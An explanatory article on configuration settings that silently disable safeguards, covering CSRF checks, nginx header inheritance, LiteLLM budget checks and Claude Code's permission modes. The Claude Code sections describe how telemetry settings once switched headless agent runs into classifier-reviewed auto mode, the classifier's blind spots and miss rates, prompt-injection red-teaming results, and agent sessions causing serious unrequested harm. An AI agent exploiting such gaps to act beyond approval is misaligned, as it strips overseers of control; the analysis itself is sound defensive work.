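# Safeguards switched off by unrelated configuration settings

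## What it means for an unrelated setting to switch off a safeguard

Software protections often depend on settings that administrators change for other reasons. Suppose a company's file-sharing site scans every upload for malware, and its administrator moves the storage to a closer region to speed up downloads. The vendor does not run the scanner in that region, so uploads still work but are no longer scanned, and nobody gets a notification.

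A *setting* is anything an operator chooses when deploying software: an option, an environment variable, a plugin, a provider, a region, or a way of running the program. A *safeguard* is a check, limit or barrier meant to reduce a particular *threat*, which is a way harm could occur. A *default* is the value the software uses when the operator doesn't specify one. The *effective configuration* is the set of values in force after the software resolves all defaults, overrides and fallbacks. It can differ considerably from what the operator wrote.

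Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016), in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems*, describe an Apache web server administrator who spent twelve hours on settings files that had no effect because a separate option, AllowOverride, was set to "None". They call this a control dependency, meaning that one parameter has effects only when another is enabled. A malware scanner that works only in certain regions also has a control dependency, but its failure is much harder to notice. The Apache administrator could see that the settings weren't working, whereas a missing scanner looks the same as a working one when there is no malware to catch.

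Such links are also hard for operators to work out themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that operators usually see the system as a black box. They did not write the code, often cannot read it, and have to infer what went wrong from logs and error messages.

### A formal definition

Write a configuration as x = (x1, ..., xn), with one entry for each setting. For each safeguard j, let s_j(x) be 1 when the safeguard is on under that configuration and 0 when it is off. Let e_j(x) be the harm to expect from threat j if the safeguard were off, which is roughly the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. Now change setting i alone, which gives a second configuration x′. The change is a *safeguard flip* when all of the following hold:

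- s_j(x) = 1 and s_j(x′) = 0;
- the operator did not ask for safeguard j to go off;
- e_j(x′) ≥ e_j(x), so the threat has not shrunk.

The counterfactual quantity e_j measures what would happen without the scanner. Few infected files get through while the scanner runs, but that doesn't mean malware is a small problem on this site. Moving the storage doesn't change who uploads files or what they upload, so e_j stays the same and the move is a flip.

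The last condition is arguably too lenient. Suppose the new region serves half as many users and the expected harm halves. Under the definition, losing the scanner then does not count as a flip, even though half the expected harm remains. A stricter test would compare the remaining harm, e_j(x′), with the money, delay and false alarms involved in keeping the safeguard on. Operators rarely have figures for either side of that comparison, so in practice the argument is usually about whether the threat fell at all, and whether it fell by enough to matter.

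The table below shows the invented file-sharing site's settings against its safeguards. A mark means that some change to the setting, with everything else held constant, turns the safeguard off.

| Setting | Malware scan | Limit on sign-in attempts | Request forgery check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan on/off | ● | | |
| Attempt limit on/off | | ● | |
| Forgery check on/off | | | ● |
| Storage region | ● | | |
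| Usage reporting | | ● | |
| Sign-in method | | ● | ● |

The marks on the diagonal in the first three rows are expected, since each safeguard has its own switch. The four marks below it are the suspect links. The storage region mark is the flip already described. The usage reporting mark is another if the limiter counts attempts through the reporting component, because an administrator who turns off reporting for privacy reasons then also removes the limit on password guessing. The two marks for the sign-in method are harder to judge, because if staff now sign in through an outside identity service, that service may or may not have become responsible for preventing password guessing. A mark off the diagonal is therefore only a reason to investigate. The table also applies to only one starting configuration, and installing a different plugin could add some marks and remove others.

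### When the dependence is justified

The remaining mark, from sign-in method to request forgery check, can have a good reason behind it. In cross-site request forgery, a page on one website causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor has signed in. The browser attaches the visitor's credentials automatically, and the receiving site makes a change the visitor never intended. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, from MDN's reference for web developers, lists three conditions that make a site vulnerable: it changes something on the server in response to requests, it relies only on cookies to recognise the user, and an attacker can predict everything else in the request. The usual check removes the last condition by putting an unpredictable value, a forgery token, into the site's own pages and rejecting any request without it.

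Django REST framework's *Authentication*, the manual page for version 3.16.1 of a Python toolkit for web interfaces, describes several sign-in methods that an operator can select with one setting. Session sign-in uses a cookie, and a signed-in client must send a valid anti-forgery token with any request that changes data. Under token sign-in, the client program writes a secret key into a header of each request. A browser does not add that header on its own, so an attacker gains nothing by having a page on another site trigger a request. If the operator switches from session to token sign-in, the forgery check can be dropped because e_j falls nearly to zero. Tying the check to the sign-in method is therefore sound, even if the operator was thinking only about mobile apps and not about forgery.

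In *Prevent Cross-Site Request Forgery (XSRF/CSRF) attacks in ASP.NET Core*, Hasan and Anderson apply the same reasoning to Microsoft's web framework. Forgery is a concern when the sign-in token is stored in a cookie, but not when it is stored in the browser's local storage, from which the client has to fetch it. They caution, however, that if an attacker injects a script into the page, the script can read local storage and send the token away. Changing one setting can thus reduce one threat and leave the site open to another, which is why the definition applies to one threat at a time.

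### "Unrelated" is a claim about the threat

A setting's name is weak evidence of whether a safeguard is still needed. The documentation of dj-rest-auth, a sign-in package for Django, lists the forgery check as unnecessary for a token in a header and optional for the same kind of token in a cookie. But a browser attaches that cookie automatically, as it does any other. Moving to tokens can therefore be a justified change or a flip, depending on whether the token is sent in a header or a cookie.

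The label "stateless" is similarly misleading, because developers sometimes assume that a server that keeps no session needs no forgery check. Spring Security's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, the manual for version 5.8 of the Java security framework, explains that this is wrong because an application can keep all of its sign-in state in a custom cookie, which the browser still sends automatically. Basic authentication has the same weakness, since the browser automatically resends the user name and password. The need for a forgery check depends on whether the browser adds the credentials automatically, which an operator can't tell from either label.

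Specialists do not always agree either. Lock writes in *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers* that an application is not vulnerable if it reads request bodies as JSON, a common data format, instead of as form data. The maintainers of Spring Security say "it depends", because an application that does not verify the declared format of a request can remain exposed. According to MDN, browsers block such requests between sites by default, but a website can relax that rule. The effect of "we only accept JSON" on e_j therefore depends on at least two other choices, which is the practical reason for writing e_j as a function of the whole configuration.

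The most careful argument about relatedness is in the comments of *DefaultCsrfProtection.cs*, Microsoft's source file for the automatic forgery check that arrived with .NET 11. The developers considered how far the check should depend on the application's cross-origin policy, which sets which other websites' scripts may read its responses. Lock calls that policy both "essentially a different concern" and "clearly related", and both descriptions seem fair. The developers considered each threat separately. They reasoned that a policy admitting any origin lets any browser read the resource, but doesn't justify letting any website change data on a user's behalf, so the check ignores such a policy. They note that honouring it would have disabled the check for writes from other sites. That would have been a clear case of an unrelated setting switching off a safeguard. A policy that names a particular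 origin does exempt that origin from the check, but only if it also allows the origin to send the user's credentials.

Lock's description of preview 6 omits that last requirement. So does *Adopt automatic CSRF protection in .NET 11* (tdykstra, 2026), a draft guide in Microsoft's documentation, whose sample policy names an origin but leaves out credentials. The code may have changed, or the explanations may have simplified it. Either way, an operator who relied on the explanations would misunderstand how the cross-origin setting affects the forgery check.

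### Weak defaults, opt-outs and bugs

A weak default is a different problem because the safeguard is already off when the software ships, before anyone changes a setting. An ordinary bug is also different, because the safeguard is on but works badly whatever the settings.

An informed opt-out fails the second condition of the definition, because the operator asked for the safeguard to be turned off. The current edition of Spring Security's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* describes a forgery check that is on by default, which developers may disable if their back end serves no browser traffic. In .NET 11, a developer can exempt a single address with a call named DisableAntiforgery, or turn off the check everywhere with a key named DisableCsrfProtection. tdykstra warns against exempting anything that browsers can reach and that relies on cookies, and calls the global key an "escape hatch".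 People will misuse both options, but anyone who types those names knows which protection they are giving up.

These boundaries are not always clear. Although the case of an administrator who picks the distant region on the first day, and so never had a scanner, looks like a weak default, its cause and remedy are the same as for an administrator who moves there later. It therefore makes more sense to read x and x′ as two configurations someone could have chosen than as a before and an after.

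It is hard to tell an opt-out from a flip when the only warning is in the manual. Hasan and Anderson state that in ASP.NET Core a set-up call named AddControllers does not enable antiforgery tokens, while AddControllersWithViews does. Neither name mentions forgery, so a developer who simply picks the shorter one probably isn't making an informed choice, unlike one who has read about the difference. A warning in the manual is also weak evidence that the operator meant to turn off a safeguard when the manual is as long as the one for the MySQL 5.5 database, which Xu and colleagues put at 4,502 pages.

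Many flips are bugs, meaning the software does something its developers didn't intend, and the vendor repairs them as such. Others are exactly what the developers intended, but they still count as flips because whether something is a flip depends on what the operator intended and on the threat.

### Failing open and failing closed

Many flips depend on what a program does when it cannot perform a check. It *fails open* if it continues without the check and *fails closed* if it refuses to continue. Had the file-sharing site failed closed, it would have rejected uploads in the new region, and colleagues would have complained to the administrator within the hour. Failing open let everyone keep working, which is the usual argument for it, but it also hid the fact that the check was missing.

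Which way of failing is safe depends on the threat. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets insiders leave in an emergency. The exit therefore protects against theft without trapping people in a fire.

The principles in that title come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight rules for designing protection. Two of them bear directly on flips. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so it refuses access unless some condition grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that explicitly grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to let someone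 in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The same reasoning applies to settings. A program can list the conditions that turn a safeguard on, which leaves it off for any plugin or region the developers did not foresee, or it can list the conditions under which the safeguard may be absent and keep it on everywhere else. The forgery check in *DefaultCsrfProtection.cs* mostly takes the second approach. Modern browsers label each request with its origin relative to the site, and when that label is present, the check accepts two values and rejects any other unless the cross-origin policy allows the sender. Its last step, however, lets through any request that has neither that label nor an origin address. This looks like failing open, which the developers justify on the grounds that such a request does not come from a browser and forgery needs one.

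The other principle is *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrust remembered results of earlier checks, because an approval may no longer hold after authority has changed. A safeguard that covers normal operation but not maintenance mode breaks this rule, as does an approval that stays in force after the settings under which someone gave it have changed.

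Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about access to stored information, and they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A malware scanner does not decide who may read a file, so applying the principles to it extends them beyond their original subject. Their point about which failures get discovered still applies reasonably well, since users complain about a safeguard that blocks too much and seldom notice one that has been switched off.

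Settings come to control safeguards they have no business controlling in several ways:

- The software computes a safeguard's default from another setting, which makes it a *conditional default*.
- An operator supplies a custom value, and it replaces a built-in one that carried a protection with it.
- Developers build a protection for some back ends, plugins or regions and leave it out of the rest.
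- A company that serves an AI model applies its filters on some routes to the model and not on others, depending on the provider, the endpoint or the sign-in method.
- A program skips a check when it runs with no person present, behind a proxy or outside a sandbox.
- An operator adjusts how an AI model produces its answers, and the model refuses harmful requests less often than its developer trained it to.

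## Defaults computed from another setting

A default is often a constant, but the program computes a conditional default at start-up. If the operator leaves an option unset, the program derives the value from another option or from conditions such as whether a certain file exists or whether this is the first run since installation.

The invented file-sharing site could have tied its limit on password guessing to usage reporting in this way:

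```
if attempt_limit is set:
    limit = attempt_limit
else if usage_reporting is on:
    limit = 5
else:
    limit = none
```

If turning off reporting also removes a default limit, someone who compares the old and new configuration files will see only the changed reporting line. The limit was never written in either file, so only the effective configuration would show that it is gone.

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, had a default of this kind for about two and a half weeks in autumn 2026. The program lets an AI model named Claude edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and its *permission mode* determines which actions Claude may take without a person's approval. During that period, turning off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic, could change the permission mode of unattended runs.

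### From telemetry to permissions

The link between the two was a set of *feature flags*, switches whose values Claude Code downloads from Anthropic's servers. The flags let Anthropic turn on a feature for some users without releasing a new version. An edition of Anthropic's *Environment variables* from before the late-September changes lists the sessions that skip the download. They include any session in which the user has set the variable DISABLE_TELEMETRY, and most sessions that reach the model through a third-party *provider*, meaning a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry.

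The affected runs were in *headless mode*, with no person present to answer questions, as in an automated build. Users start such runs with the command `claude -p` or through the Agent SDK, a library for building programs on top of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, before version 2.1.302 these runs could start in auto mode if they had no permission mode set and did not fetch feature flags. Simplified, the logic was roughly this:

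```
flags_fetched = telemetry is on and provider is Anthropic

if permission_mode is set:
    mode = permission_mode
else if flags_fetched:
    mode = "manual"
else:
    mode = "auto"
```

Anthropic's wording implies the middle branch but does not state it. As of version 2.1.302, headless runs with no permission mode set start in Manual mode whether or not they fetch flags.

Anthropic's changelog (2026) records how the default changed. In August, the company made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans only. A session without feature flags still started in Manual mode, so turning off telemetry then led to more approval prompts. On 25 September, Anthropic extended the auto default to interactive sessions on third-party providers or with telemetry off, and on 29 September it did the same for headless runs, "like interactive sessions". On 16 October, it reversed the headless change.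 That entry includes no reason for the reversal, but it lists runs on a fresh install as a third affected group.

On a fresh install, Claude Code may not have downloaded its flags by the time it needs them. Anthropic warns that a first session can therefore start in a different permission mode from the next one. Many build systems create a new machine for every job, so every run may be a first run. An engineer who tested the same configuration on a laptop could have seen a different mode from the one used on the build server.

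The variable is also easy to misread. Claude Code checks only whether DISABLE_TELEMETRY contains any text, so DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0 turns telemetry off, although many other variables in the same program treat 0 as "no". An operator could write that line to keep telemetry on and instead turn it off, which would also change any default that depends on it.

Someone who set DISABLE_TELEMETRY for privacy reasons had little reason to think about permissions. Anthropic's *Data usage*, the page they would probably check, describes the setting as a way to opt out of metrics on latency, reliability and usage patterns. It also explains that telemetry is off by default on Bedrock and several other cloud providers, so operators there could have been affected without setting anything.

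### What the two modes do when nobody is present

In Manual mode, Claude Code needs a person's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In a headless run, nobody is there to approve these actions, so Claude Code denies them. Operators can approve them in advance in several ways, including *allow rules*, which name permitted tools or commands, and a callback that lets the operator's own program decide.

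Auto mode replaces the person with a *classifier*, a second AI model that reviews some actions before they run. Claude Code first applies the operator's allow, ask and deny rules. It then approves read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach.

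The table compares the modes in a headless run. It assumes that the operator has written no rules except where a row mentions one.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the working directory | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary file there | Denied | Runs without classifier review |
| Push commits to the repository's main branch | Denied | Classifier allows it by default |
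| Overwrite the branch's history with a force push | Denied | Classifier blocks it by default |
| Run a command that a narrow allow rule covers | Runs | Usually runs without classifier review |
| Run a command that a deny rule covers | Denied | Denied |

An operator would have noticed the difference in the second and third rows, if at all. A build job meant only to comment on code could have gained the ability to change it and push the result.

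The classifier works from limited information, partly on purpose. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of Claude's proposed actions, but not the results of those actions. This prevents text on a malicious web page that Claude has read from reaching the classifier directly, but it also withholds command output that would show the next step is dangerous. Anthropic makes some exceptions, such as telling the classifier whether a repository has unsaved work before a command that would discard that work.

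According to Anthropic's configuration reference, the classifier by default trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes. It treats other destinations as external until the operator lists them. A user can override some of its blocks by explicitly asking for the exact action, but not the rule against sending data out of the organisation. An operator who needs a firm limit can use a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

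In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Headless runs mostly lose this protection because they usually have no prompt to go back to. Anthropic states that the blocked action still does not run, but Claude keeps working.

### Whether auto mode weakened protection

Anthropic built auto mode to address approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people who click "approve" all day no longer reading what they approve. The fatigue came from the earlier default, which asked users to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls that default "purposefully conservative."

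Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude put to them, so they evidently could say no when they read something properly. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks.

The company also ran a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode caught 800 that a person had approved, people caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

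That is a large gap, and careless clicking probably explains most of it. But the testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and developers might check a command more carefully if it targeted their own database. The comparison from real use is weaker.

Anthropic re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

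Anthropic also commissioned outside attacks on the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so 7% is not an estimate of everyday misses. Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, which places hostile instructions in text the model reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models were resisting nearly all of these attacks themselves, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier added.

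This is reasonably good evidence that, in interactive sessions, auto mode is more reliable than the tired reviewer it replaced. The evidence doesn't apply to headless runs, because every comparison with Manual mode had a person answering prompts. In a headless run, Manual mode denies any call that would otherwise prompt a person. It would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, including the 116 that auto mode let through, if no allow rule covered them.

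An operator whose build keeps failing on denied calls may well add a rule that allows any shell command. In Manual mode, that rule lets dangerous commands run without review. Auto mode suspends such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. A headless run with a blanket allow rule was therefore probably safer in auto mode, while a run with no allow rules or only narrow ones was less safe in that mode.

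For that second group, the change meets the definition of a safeguard flip because disabling telemetry turned off the automatic denial of unapproved actions, the operator had not asked for that, and the agent was no less likely to do something harmful. The classifier reduced the effect, but it allowed ordinary pushes, and most file edits never reached it. Since the reversal, such runs fail closed, so operators soon find out about a missing permission.

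### Other derived defaults in the same program

Claude Code's *plan mode* has a similar dependence, which is still described in the current documentation. In plan mode, Claude researches a task and proposes changes, and the program normally blocks edits until a person approves the plan. A separate start-up flag, --allow-dangerously-skip-permissions, makes the mode that bypasses permission checks available during the session without activating it. Anthropic says that when bypass is available in an interactive terminal session, the program no longer enforces plan mode's blocks. Claude is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit runs without a prompt.

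The risk is that an unwanted change is made before anyone has agreed to it. Anthropic gives no reason for the link, but the developers may have seen little left to protect, since a user who has made bypass available could switch to it with a few key presses. The flag's name also makes clear that something dangerous is involved. But a user who makes bypass available for later and then selects plan mode is asking for more caution at that moment, and gets less than plan mode normally provides. In October 2026, Anthropic added a one-time note telling users when plan mode won't ask before most edits or commands because bypass is available, but it did not restore the block.

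Claude Code ignores the value "auto" for the starting permission mode in the settings file inside a project's repository. According to Anthropic, the program then uses its built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings file. In interactive sessions, that default is now auto mode. A user who has chosen Manual mode in a personal file can therefore start in auto mode after opening a project whose file specifies auto mode. Passing the permission mode on the command line avoids the problem, because the program checks there first.

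Some conditional defaults are justified. An organisation that handles medical records can have Anthropic apply a configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Sessions there then start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, and the terminal displays a message about it. The HIPAA configuration is relevant to the threat, because a mistaken upload of patient records is worse than most mistaken uploads, and it makes the default stricter.

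Telemetry still affects how Claude Code reviews actions, but turning it off now mostly makes the review stricter. Anthropic's servers normally run the classifier's check as part of the session, and if they don't, Claude Code can send its own classifier requests. According to Anthropic, since 6 November 2026 auto mode sessions with telemetry or feature flags off no longer have that fallback, except on Bedrock and two other cloud providers. If the server can't check an action in one of these sessions, Claude Code prompts a person about it or denies it. Turning off telemetry in the VS Code editor can have the same effect, because since 26 October that setting has also set DISABLE_TELEMETRY for Claude Code sessions.

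The 6 November release also added a variable, CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS, that stops the flag download and leaves telemetry on. DISABLE_TELEMETRY still turns off both, so the new variable doesn't help an operator who wants to turn off telemetry for privacy but keep the flag download.

Anthropic kept at least one protection independent of unrelated settings. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. According to Anthropic's data usage page, this check runs on every provider, even when the variable for blocking all nonessential traffic is set. The check has its own switch, whose name refers to web fetching. If a company's firewall blocks the check, the fetch fails, so the administrator finds out.

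### Why developers write defaults this way

In most of these cases, the developers used the second setting to infer something they could not observe. The availability of bypass mode suggests that a user accepts risk, and the HIPAA configuration suggests sensitive data. Missing feature flags mean only that Anthropic has no current instructions for that installation. This kind of inference works as long as people change the setting for the reason the developers had in mind. Turning off telemetry to protect customer data, for example, doesn't show how far someone trusts an agent with the company's code.

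The other recurring reason is consistency. Anthropic said on 29 September that it wanted headless runs to behave like interactive ones, and several neighbouring changelog entries make installations without telemetry behave like the rest. Consistent behaviour helps users, but Manual mode depends on whether a person is there to answer, and headless runs differ from interactive sessions in that respect.

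## Custom settings that replace built-in protections

An operator can also lose protections by adding a custom setting. The operator might supply one custom part, such as an extra response header or a different way of checking credentials, to a program that has a set of built-in protections. If the program treats that part as a replacement for the whole set, the other protections no longer apply.

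The invented file-sharing site could ship with two upload rules, one of which its administrator wants to relax for video files:

```
# shipped with the program
upload_rules:
    malware_scan: on
    size_limit: 100 MB

# written by the administrator
upload_rules:
    size_limit: 500 MB
```

A program that *merges* the two blocks raises the size limit and keeps scanning. A program that *replaces* one block with the other raises the size limit and stops scanning. Let B be the built-in rules, C the custom ones and E the effective configuration, and let k be the name of any rule:

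- Merging: E(k) = C(k) if the operator wrote rule k, and E(k) = B(k) otherwise.
- Replacing: E = C if the operator wrote any rule at all, and E = B otherwise.

Under replacement, the operator's first custom line removes all the built-in entries. The administrator's file looks the same under both rules, so reading it doesn't show which one the program follows. Other programs *append*, keeping every entry from the built-in and custom blocks, even two entries for the same rule.

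### Response headers in nginx

nginx is a web server whose configuration consists of nested blocks. An `http` block covers everything, a `server` block usually covers one site, and a `location` block covers some of that site's addresses. The `add_header` directive attaches a header to the server's responses, and several common headers tell the browser to protect the visitor.

```
server {
    add_header X-Frame-Options "DENY" always;
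    add_header Strict-Transport-Security "max-age=31536000" always;

    location /account/ {
        add_header Cache-Control "no-store" always;
    }
}
```

X-Frame-Options stops other sites from showing the page inside a frame, where they could trick a visitor into clicking on it. Strict-Transport-Security, or HSTS, tells the browser to use only encrypted connections to the site, here for a year. Suppose the administrator has just added the Cache-Control line so that browsers on shared computers don't keep copies of account pages. The responses from /account/ change as follows:

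| Header | Before the new line | After it | After it, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Frame-Options | Sent | Missing | Sent |
| Strict-Transport-Security | Sent | Missing | Sent |
| Cache-Control | Not set | Sent | Sent |

An nginx configuration block inherits headers from the level above only if it has no `add_header` line of its own, according to NGINX's reference page *Module ngx_http_headers_module*. *Redefining Response Headers by add_header Directive*, from the manual for the nginx configuration checker Gixy, shows this with real responses from nginx 1.10.2. The home page's response includes X-Frame-Options, but the response from a location that sets two caching headers does not.

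The loss of X-Frame-Options is a clear case of an unrelated setting switching off a safeguard, since a caching rule does nothing to stop another site from framing the account page. The loss of HSTS matters less here because browsers remember that header for the whole site, so a visitor who has already loaded the home page keeps the protection. The home page still sends both headers, so an administrator who checks only that page will find nothing wrong.

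Setting one security header can cancel another. *Add inherited keyword for altering directive inheritance*, Haravikk's request to the developers from the time of nginx 1.8.0, describes an attempt to set X-Frame-Options once for all sites in the `http` block. The header had no effect on most of them. The encrypted sites in particular already set HSTS in their own `server` blocks, which cancelled the inherited header.

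About two years later, a user called aeris added a worse case to Haravikk's request. An upgrade to a vendor's nginx configuration had put one new header on the site's root location, and the site lost HSTS, its content security policy and its other security headers, though the administrator had not edited anything. *Fix missing HSTS header for some URLs due to nginx "directive inheritance"* (Klausen, 2024) repaired a similar gap at the Linux distribution Arch Linux by moving the HSTS header into a shared snippet, which the configuration now includes before all `add_header` lines. Neither report mentions an attack, but both concern people who knew enough about these headers to set them deliberately.

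nginx has had a built-in remedy since version 1.29.3, which NGINX (2025) released on 28 October 2025 in its mainline branch, where new features first appear. The remedy is a directive named `add_header_inherit`, which takes one of three values:

- `on` keeps the old rule, and is the default.
- `off` stops the block from inheriting any headers.
- `merge` adds the headers from the level above to the block's own.

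Setting `add_header_inherit merge;` at the top level applies it to every nested block unless a block overrides it. Version 1.30.0 brought the 1.29 features into the stable branch, and *Update dependency nginx/nginx to release-1.30.1* lists the new directive among its changes. NGINX (2026) released 1.30.1 on 13 May 2026.

Upgrading alone does not fix the problem, because the default has not changed. The value `on` is also easy to misread. An administrator who writes `add_header_inherit on;` to make headers inherit gets the same behaviour that caused the problem. NGINX's documentation gives no reason for keeping the old default. Changing it would presumably have broken some sites, such as one that relies on it to let a partner show a particular page in a frame.

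For NGINX's `merge` setting, the code Arutyunyan contributed in *Headers filter* copies all the parent's headers into the block without comparing names. If both levels set the same header, the response therefore carries both values. NGINX, however, announced that global headers stay in place unless the operator explicitly overrides them, which sounds like a merge by header name.

Sending both values causes trouble with a content security policy, a header that lists the sources from which a page may load scripts, images and other content. A browser enforces every policy it receives with a page, so an additional policy can only tighten the rules. Suppose an administrator wants looser rules for an admin page. With `merge`, the strict site-wide policy still applies, and the page may visibly fail. Without `merge`, the looser policy takes effect, but the page silently loses every other inherited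 header unless the administrator repeats them.

### Custom authentication in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway for AI models. Applications send their requests to it, and it forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. By default, callers identify themselves with *virtual keys* that LiteLLM issues. An administrator can attach limits to these keys and to the people and teams that use them, including a budget, a list of permitted models, and a *rate limit* on requests or tokens per minute. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which providers measure and price text.)

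A company that already has its own sign-in system can supply a custom handler, a Python function that receives each request and its credential. The handler either rejects the caller or returns an object describing who the caller is. LiteLLM's *Custom Auth* warns that returning this object "does not enable every authorization check". A handler could return the following:

```
return UserAPIKeyAuth(
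    api_key=api_key,
    team_id="research",
    rpm_limit=60,
    models=["small-model"],
    expires=contract_end,
    max_budget=100,
)
```

Without further flags, LiteLLM enforces only the limit of sixty requests a minute in this configuration. It does not enforce the other three limits listed: one permitted model, an expiry date and a budget of $100.

The other limits depend on two flags. The first, `custom_auth_run_common_checks`, makes LiteLLM load the records of the caller's team, user and project from its database and apply the limits stored there. The second, `enable_post_custom_auth_checks`, turns on several checks that run after the handler has accepted a caller. The fullest breakdown is in LiteLLM's *自訂驗證* ("Custom Authentication"), a Chinese translation of a longer edition of the same manual page:

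| Limit | What it needs under custom authentication |
|---|---|
| Rate limits for a key, user, team or end user | No flag, if the handler returns them |
| Rate limits per model for a key or team | No flag, if the handler returns them |
| Budgets and permitted models for a team, user or project | Common checks |
| Rate limits per model on a project's record | Common checks |
| Budget for an end user | Either flag |
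| Expiry date of a key | Post-authentication checks |
| Budget per model for a key | Post-authentication checks |
| Permitted models for a key | Both flags |
| Overall budget for a key (`max_budget`) | Not supported |

Even the limits that need no flag apply only if the handler includes them. The sample handler in the current manual returns only a key and a user name, so a developer who copies it gets none of those rate limits. LiteLLM also silently skips a per-model limit if the model's name doesn't exactly match the name in the request. According to the translated page, this happened at the travel company Expedia.

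A rate limit is a poor substitute for a budget. LiteLLM's release notes list Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at $5 per million input tokens. At that price, a team limited to 100,000 tokens a minute could spend $0.50 a minute, or $720 a day, even if every token were input. The team would exceed a $100 budget in three hours and twenty minutes. A runaway script is just as likely under the company's own sign-in system as under LiteLLM's keys, so losing the budget check is a safeguard flip. Whether losing the expiry check matters depends more on the handler, since no protection is lost if the company's sign-in system already rejects expired credentials.

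The common checks flag can also remove a rate limit. When the flag is off, LiteLLM takes a project's per-model rate limits from the object that the handler returns, but turning it on makes LiteLLM discard those limits and use the project's database record instead. An operator who turns on the flag to enforce budgets can therefore lose a rate limit that worked before, unless someone has copied it into the record.

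### A default chosen for speed

The post-authentication checks used to run every time a custom handler accepted a caller, looking up end-user budgets, token expiry, and team and organisation limits in the database. A code change by Dholakia, *fix(auth): make post-custom-auth checks opt-in via litellm_settings*, moved them behind the flag. Dholakia said they had cut throughput by about 44% in deployments that used custom authentication and did not need them.

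If throughput fell by 44%, a gateway that handled 1,000 requests a second would have handled about 560. Dholakia's description of the change doesn't give the hardware or workload behind the figure. CodSpeed's *fix(auth): gate post-custom-auth DB lookups behind opt-in flag*, an automatic speed report on the merged version, shows almost no difference across sixteen benchmarks, but none of them authenticates a caller. They time operations such as counting tokens and looking up prices, so they aren't evidence for or against the 44% figure.

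Database lookups on every request would plausibly slow a busy gateway considerably, and a company that tracks spending elsewhere gains nothing from them. But the new default applies to every company with a custom handler, whether or not it tracks spending elsewhere. An operator who had relied on LiteLLM to reject expired tokens would have lost that check by upgrading. There may have been few such operators, since the word "regression" suggests that the checks, or at least their slowness, were fairly new.

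LiteLLM's release notes for *v1.83.10*, dated 27 April 2026, cover the change in one line of a long list of bug fixes. The line mentions "DB lookups" but not budgets or expiry. The notes for the next series, *v1.84.0*, gave far more prominence to a change that tightened a default. Some LiteLLM addresses pass requests straight through to another service, and anyone could previously call them if their `auth` setting was left out. Version 1.84.0 made authentication the default for these addresses. Its notes put the change first among the highlights and explained who was affected and how to restore the old behaviour. The loosened default in v1.83.10 needed a warning more, because operators were less likely to discover it for themselves.

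Enforcement of a key's list of permitted models changed in a similar way during development. According to the commits listed on CodSpeed, a proposal first made LiteLLM enforce the list under custom authentication. Less than two weeks later, the same developer made the check opt-in.

LiteLLM's earlier release notes, *v1.55.10*, list running the common checks under custom authentication as a feature of the paid enterprise edition. The translated manual page describes the current flag without mentioning a licence.

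### The case for replacement

The main argument for replacement is that it is predictable. If a custom block replaces everything above it, an administrator can tell what applies by reading only that block. In *Are headers set in the server block inherited to all location blocks*, a discussion on the nginx mailing list, Daly points out that nearly all inheriting nginx directives follow the same rule as `add_header`. Someone who has learned the rule can apply it almost everywhere, and an exception for headers would be one more thing to remember.

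Maxim Dounin, an nginx developer, gave a more practical defence when he declined Haravikk's request. He argued that each directive would need its own code to support merging, and that users would soon want ways to override, extend and cancel inherited values. He expected the result to be a bloated "inheritance editor". He preferred to give important headers their own directives with independent inheritance, as nginx already does for caching with `expires`. In the earlier example, the administrator could have written `expires -1;`, which sends Cache-Control with the value "no-cache". That is weaker than "no-store", but the security headers would still be inherited because `expires` isn't an `add_header` line. This approach works well where such a directive exists, but Dounin did not name one for HSTS or X-Frame-Options.

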